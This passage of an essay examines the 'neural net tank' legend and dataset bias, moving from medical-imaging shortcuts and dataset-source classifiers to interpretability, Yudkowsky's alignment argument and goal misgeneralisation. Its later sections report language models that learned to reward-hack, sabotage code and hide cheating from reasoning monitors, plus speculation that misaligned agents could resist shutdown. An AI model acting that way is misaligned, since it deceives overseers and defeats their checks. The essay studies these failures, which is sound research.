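These networks had all started from ImageNet training, as Branwen says they normally would, but that did not protect them. Still, a score of 0.815 is well above guessing, and far from the collapse in the tank story. It is also higher than the 0.725 and 0.756 that networks trained on a single hospital scored in Indiana, although Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, too few to be confident about that ranking.

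According to *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, a 2021 paper from Lombardy, most published studies of early COVID-19 detectors took their X-rays of patients without the disease from a database of children aged one to five. A network that compared those with X-rays of adult COVID-19 patients could have scored well by telling adults from children.

Other medical systems have done better in new settings. *Development and validation of an abnormality-derived deep-learning diagnostic system* (2022) describes a system for diagnosing chest diseases that reached an AUC of 0.882 on CT scans and 0.841 on X-rays when its developers tested it at a different hospital, with different scanners and poorer images.

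### Guessing where a photograph came from

Collections of ordinary photographs also differ in ways a classifier can detect. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), Torralba and Efros showed that a simple classifier could guess, well above chance, which of 12 research collections a photograph belonged to. They also tested classifiers on each other's collections. Branwen quotes one result, in which a car detector trained on ImageNet fell from 57 to 36 per cent when tested on cars from another collection, PASCAL. He is optimistic because none of the classifiers fell to near zero, but this one still lost more than a third of its accuracy on what was supposed to be the same task.

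Researchers then spent a decade building larger and more varied collections. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the guessing game with three of them, each holding between 12 million and a billion images from the internet. Their network correctly classified 84.7 per cent of held-out images by source, compared with 33.3 per cent expected by chance. Twenty machine learning researchers, with unlimited time to browse the training images, averaged 45.4 per cent.

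Liu and He also ran a control in which they drew three imitation "datasets" at random from a single collection, so the network could tell them apart only by memorising the images. With few enough images, it reached 100 per cent accuracy in training but only about 33 per cent on held-out images, which is no better than chance. The held-out test revealed this overfitting. The real collections, however, differed in ways that carried over to new images.

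Their results also complicate Branwen's point about altered copies. With 10,000 training images from each collection, cropping, recolouring and blending the images raised accuracy from 43.2 to 72.4 per cent. Altering images makes them harder to memorise, but it doesn't stop a network from learning a cue that remains in the altered copies. A network that can't memorise the images may learn such a cue better.

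To find out what cue the network was using, Liu and He blurred the images, added noise and changed the colours. Accuracy stayed high, so they concluded that the network was using more than low-level traces of how the images had been processed. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) dispute this in *What Are We Really Measuring?*. The collections contain images of different sizes, and programs resize them all to 224 by 224 pixels before training. Resizing leaves faint patterns that depend on the original size, and blurring or recolouring doesn't remove all of them.

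They gave three trained networks 1,000 meaningless computer-generated textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in the DataComp collection. The networks assigned between 746 and 831 of them to DataComp. Next, they shrank every photograph to 112 by 112 pixels before enlarging it to the usual size, which blurs the differences between resizing patterns. Accuracy fell from 84–87 per cent to 68–72 per cent. Finally, they trained networks only on the errors that resizing introduces, with the photograph subtracted, and accuracy rose to 88–89 per cent.

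This is strong evidence that networks can use a cue that nobody would notice by looking at the pictures. Saleknia and Sabokrou started from ImageNet training, standardised the pixels, and cropped, recoloured and blurred the training images, so most of Branwen's safeguards were in place. They overstate the result when they say that the real differences in content largely vanish. Shrinking a photograph also destroys some of its content, and 68 per cent is still twice what guessing would give. They also grouped the images by content, without using the source labels, and the groups matched the sources 47 per cent of the time, which they call near chance. Chance is 33 per cent, and a simple classifier trained on the same description of the content reached 67 per cent.

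The network in the guessing game is trained to identify the source, so training rewards it for finding traces of the source. In a tank detector or a pneumonia detector, those traces matter only if the source is correlated with the label, as it was with the hospitals.

### Is the problem exaggerated?

In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Branwen concludes that dataset bias is real but that the tank story exaggerates it. He argues that if the bias were serious and common, people could cite many deployed systems that it had made useless and would not need to repeat a fiction.

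He is right about the severity. In the story a perfect score drops to chance, while the pneumonia network and the car detector got worse but still worked. He also usefully distinguishes a confound from a cue that stays reliable. One skin cancer classifier was more likely to label a growth malignant if the photograph included a ruler, because dermatologists measure the growths that worry them. As long as they do, the ruler stays informative and p stays high.

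Branwen's argument about frequency is much weaker. A team that tests only on held-out examples from its own collection will not see how much accuracy drops on data from elsewhere, so the shortage of known failures may partly reflect a shortage of tests. When Zech and colleagues published in 2018, they knew of no earlier study that had checked whether networks for reading X-rays worked on data from elsewhere. Branwen says that standard held-out data caught most of the real cases he lists, but finding Dietterich's bubbles required a saliency map, and finding the pneumonia shortcut required data from a third hospital.

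Branwen also expects the problem to be self-limiting, because each error a deployed system makes can become a new training example. That works when somebody finds out the right answer and adds it to the training data, but a hospital that misses a case of pneumonia may not learn of it for some time, if at all.

### Looking inside the network

Fraser explained all this by saying that nobody can analyse a network of more than a few dozen neurons. Dietterich's team only needed to know whether the classifier was using the insects, and a saliency map showed them this without a full analysis, even though the network must have been far larger than Fraser's limit.

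However, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that saliency maps and several other methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon's brain scan. A saliency map is therefore best treated as a hypothesis to test, for example by photographing the same insects without bubbles.

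Explaining everything a network does is a much larger task, and two leading groups have turned away from it. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to more immediate problems. Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand fully how its models work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that over the past year the team has shifted towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, including methods that inspect a model's internal activity for problems that don't show in its written reasoning.

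Researchers at the company Goodfire are more optimistic. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that individual neurons are much easier to understand than most of the field believed. He and his colleagues could once interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer of a well-known image classifier. After he changed the design, without enlarging the network or changing its training data, he could interpret 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also find that neurons have concise descriptions and behave predictably, but Cammarata is a co-author, so this is not independent support.

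Fraser's limit of a few dozen neurons is wrong on any of these views. But a network could rely on a confound even if every neuron in it had a clear description. A neuron that responded to bubbles would be easy to describe, but someone would still have to know that bubbles have nothing to do with an insect's species.

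## The story as an argument about AI alignment

Yudkowsky told the tank story because he thought a much more powerful system could make the same kind of mistake, with far worse results. He was writing about what researchers now call alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. The network in the story only labelled photographs, so its mistake cost the Army some money, but an AI that acts on what it has learned could do much more damage.

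### Hibbard's proposal and Yudkowsky's argument

The argument was directed at a proposal in the computer scientist Bill Hibbard's 2001 article *Super-Intelligent Machines*. Hibbard proposed building simple machines that would learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more intelligent ones, with human happiness as a reward and unhappiness as a punishment. Hibbard hoped to give the machines an unconditional love for all humans.

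In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky asked whether a network trained in this way would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same category as a smiling human face. If it did, a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, might fill the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". He gave his reasoning more fully in *Magical Categories*, the blog post of August 2008 in which he retold the tank story. It comes down to four premises:

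1. Any practical set of labelled examples fits more than one concept.
2. The examples don't settle which of these concepts a system learns. That depends on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some rules to others.
3. The makers test the system in conditions like those of its training, where the intended concept and its rivals give the same answers.
4. A powerful system later acts in conditions where the concepts come apart, some of which it creates itself.

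It follows that an AI could pass all its makers' tests and then pursue something they never wanted.

Yudkowsky supports the first premise with arithmetic. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, each either on or off, so there are N = 2^65,536 possible images. A concept assigns "yes" or "no" to each image, so there are 2^N possible concepts. Each new labelled example rules out half the remaining concepts, so 2^(N − n) still fit after n examples. The 100 training photographs in the tank story would still leave 2^(N − 100) concepts. Examples alone could single out one concept only if somebody labelled every possible image.

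This proves the first premise but is little evidence of danger, because the same count applies to every classifier that works well. Nearly all of those concepts are arbitrary groupings that no real system would learn. The argument therefore depends on how often a system's inductive bias favours a concept that its makers would reject, which Yudkowsky does not estimate.

He illustrates the last two premises with an AI trained on three smiles, labelled positive, and on some frowns, cats, a boat and a car, labelled negative. After becoming a superintelligence, it comes across another human smile and some molecular smiley faces. A rule that accepts only the human smile from this new group fits the training examples, but so does a rule that also accepts the molecular faces. The makers would want the first rule, but nothing they showed the AI distinguishes it from the second.

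Sometimes the people labelling the training data couldn't have foreseen a case the AI would need to judge. Yudkowsky points out that pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece would not teach an AI whether switching off someone's life support is murder. Nobody had life support then, so the people labelling the pictures would never have had to think about it.

### Hibbard's reply

In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) had already answered a draft of the chapter. He objected that even simple neural networks can learn to tell tiny smiley faces from human faces. He also accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by assuming an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to see that difference.

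In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky resolves the alleged contradiction by distinguishing between telling two things apart and deciding which of them count as members of a category. Someone who says the Mona Lisa is smiling knows that she is made of paint. Similarly, a superintelligence could see every difference between a molecular smiley and a human face and still count both as smiles.

Hibbard's point about training is harder to dismiss. Once somebody has thought of molecular smiley faces, engineers can include them in the training data as examples of what doesn't count. Yudkowsky replies, in effect, that nobody can think of every borderline case in advance. That is true, but people don't need to if the system extends the concept roughly as they would. Hibbard expected machines to become good at this, and today's language models can easily explain why a drawing of a smile is not a happy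 person.

Readers on LessWrong still disagree about whether this refutes the post. Yudkowsky's defenders say he always expected an advanced AI to understand what people want, and doubted only that it would care. The post gives some support to both sides. It describes the main problem as conveying the boundaries of categories such as "good". Language models have made that look easier than it did in 2008, but a system can understand a concept without having it as a goal.

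Near the end, Yudkowsky also supposes that the AI has learned exactly which human expressions Hibbard would call smiles. While the AI is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, but once it is powerful enough, it can wire their faces into permanent smiles. Unlike the tank network, this AI has learned the concept it was supposed to learn, and the mistake is Hibbard's choice of smiles as the goal.

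Hibbard revised the proposal in 2004 so that people's expressions of agreement would reinforce the machine's definition of happiness. Yudkowsky thought an AI could also satisfy the revised version by mass-producing imitations of people agreeing.

### Branwen's objections

Branwen thinks people should worry about choosing the wrong goal, and *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* argues that the tank story distracts them from that danger. He expects biased data to correct itself, which assumes that people can still retrain a system after it has gone wrong. They usually can with a classifier, but Yudkowsky was writing about an AI that might be too powerful to correct after its first serious mistake. Branwen's point is a good reason to worry less about ordinary software, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky.

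Branwen also thinks the story makes people complacent by suggesting that neural networks are toys that fail in obvious and rather funny ways. He is more concerned about adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a network that otherwise works perfectly. This is a fair criticism of the many versions that end with a joke, although even in Fraser's version the failure was discovered only because the Pentagon paid for more photographs.

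His main objection concerns reward misspecification, or training a system on an objective that differs from what its designers want. One of his examples is a program that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing game. The program earned points for hitting targets along the course, and it learned to go round in circles hitting targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

The designers needed to change the reward. More data would not have helped, because the agent had correctly learned that circling scored well, and a better learning algorithm might have discovered the trick sooner. The tank network's designers, by contrast, had the right objective and needed different photographs. Branwen concludes that a system that competently pursues the wrong objective is more worrying than one that fails at the right objective because somebody collected its data carelessly.

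### When the reward is right

Even with a correct reward, a system can learn to do the wrong thing well because of its training data. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding it for the results of its actions. In their best-known experiment, the agent played CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and tries to reach a coin. The agent received 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward exactly matched the researchers' goal.

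In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The game generated many different levels, so the agent could not memorise a route, and it learned to reach the coin reliably. The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

During training, going right had earned the same reward as going to the coin, just as detecting clouds had given the same answers as detecting tanks. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. An agent trained on a correct objective learns a different goal that matched the objective during training, and pursues that goal competently in new conditions.

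To check whether the agent was heading for the wall instead, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran straight through every time. Yet the part of the program that estimates future reward gave its highest value to positions just before the wall. That part and the part that chooses actions had learned different substitutes for the coin, which was what the researchers had rewarded.

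Calling any of this a "goal" needs some justification, since a program that merely repeats a habit can also miss a coin. The researchers' definition compares two probabilities for a trajectory τ, the record of what the agent did. One, p_agt(τ), is its probability if the agent is pursuing some reward, and the other, p_dev(τ), is its probability if the agent is following a rule without any goal. An agent shows goal misgeneralisation if it earns little reward in the new conditions and, on average,

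p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

In a small grid world, an agent that walked to the goal's old position had a calculated probability of 0.9999 of being goal-directed, while one that got stuck had a probability of about 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds, so the claim that the CoinRun agent has the goal of moving right is an interpretation of its behaviour, though the wall experiment supports it.

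Another experiment closely matches Yudkowsky's first two premises. The researchers trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Nothing in its training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered, and the agent's own bias was towards colour.

| System | Was the training objective right? | What it learned | What happened |
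|---|---|---|---|
| Tank network, in Fraser's story | Yes | Cloudy means tank | On new photographs, it did no better than chance |
| Boat-racing agent | No, it rewarded hitting targets | Circling for points | It scored points without finishing the race |
| CoinRun agent | Yes | Moving right | In new levels, it played skilfully but usually missed the coin |

The CoinRun agent doesn't fit Branwen's contrast between bad data and bad rewards. Its failure came from the data, as the tank network's did, but it was competent at the wrong thing, like the boat. Branwen remarks that reinforcement learning rewards an agent for doing the right thing whatever its reasons. He offers this as a reason to worry about rewards, but it also describes well how the CoinRun agent went wrong.

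More varied data did help here. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became much better at going to it. Rohin Shah, who had proposed the term goal misgeneralisation, repeated the experiment with colleagues in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). After training with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level, their agent could find coins placed anywhere. But in a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues had to vary the cheese's position over quite a large area before the agent stopped heading for the corner. In all these cases the researchers knew which feature to vary because they had introduced the confound themselves.

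The tank network is an imperfect analogy for an agent that has learned the wrong goal, because the two fail differently. On new photographs the network is useless, and its owner finds out by counting the wrong answers. It can still detect cloud, so in a sense it too remains competent, and Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that lost ability and a wrong goal are hard to separate in a classifier. But a classifier only gives answers, whereas an agent can use its intact skills to pursue the wrong goal. The researchers argue that this makes goal misgeneralisation potentially more dangerous than incompetence, and that an advanced system of this kind might even stop people from shutting it down. Their experiments show agents competently pursuing the wrong goal in simple games, but the claims about greater danger and resistance to shutdown are extrapolation.

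Later work has looked for agents that could correct themselves. *CoinRun* (2023) presents one called ACE, which kept learning in the new levels without any reward information and, according to the paper, generalised to the right goal. This is closer to the self-correction Branwen expects, but the agent needed experience of the new levels first, so the method would be little help if the first mistake were the one that mattered.

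### Language models

In language models, the two problems can occur together. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic and Redwood Research gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks and trained it on real tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users and attempted to sabotage code, including the code for the study. Safety training with chat-style prompts then made it behave well in chat-style tests, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

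This case began with a faulty reward, so it isn't purely goal misgeneralisation. But the safety training failed much as the tank network did. The tests resembled the training, and good results on them did not carry over to different conditions. Why training makes some traits more common is still an open question. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure the pressures involved, because arguments on the subject have so far been mostly qualitative.

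Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers read this reasoning for signs of trouble, although it is not always a faithful record, as the title of Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) indicates. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. "Shortcuts" here means cheating, such as getting credit for a task without doing it properly, rather than learning a rule from confounded data.

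Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) for a training run that applied a penalty to the model's reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, terms associated with cheating became 61 per cent less frequent, but solutions with the characteristics of cheating became 26 per cent more common. The share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If those solutions are a fair measure of how often the model cheated, unmentioned cheating became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1). In a comparable run without the penalty, the model continued to mention cheating about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change.

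At the start of Google's training run, the model mentioned its cheating nearly nine times out of ten, so a penalty for mentioning it must have looked much like a penalty for cheating. The training then weakened the link between the two, which made reading the model's reasoning a less reliable way to catch cheating. Google gave this as a reason for not penalising what its models write in their reasoning. The tank story is similar, though Google did not make the comparison. In that story, the link between weather and tanks broke because somebody took new photographs, not because of the training.

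Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. How reassuring this is depends on how the testers detected cheating. Testers who relied on the models' written reasoning would also count fewer cases if the models kept cheating but stopped mentioning it.

### Whether to go on telling it

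Fraser thought it didn't really matter whether the tank story was true. It doesn't matter for Yudkowsky's first premise, because an invented set of photographs can fit two concepts as well as a real set can.

In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Branwen argues against keeping the story as a "noble lie". Listeners can't learn from a legend how common or serious dataset bias is. Researchers who build tools to find such faults can't use it either, because they need real networks for testing. He also thinks fiction such as *The Terminator* already has too much influence on discussions of AI risk.

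Real cases can illustrate the same points as the tank story. Dietterich's insect case illustrates the point about data just as well, and he witnessed it himself. For alignment, the CoinRun agent is a better example than the tanks or the insects because it acts on what it has learned. Langosco and colleagues also published their code, so other people can repeat the experiment.

Replacing the legend with another example requires some care. Branwen's list of misspecified rewards includes a program for planning a NASA mission to Mars. Its objective was to maximise the total number of days the crew survived, and its best plan was to kill two thirds of them. The only source he gives is someone called "iand675".
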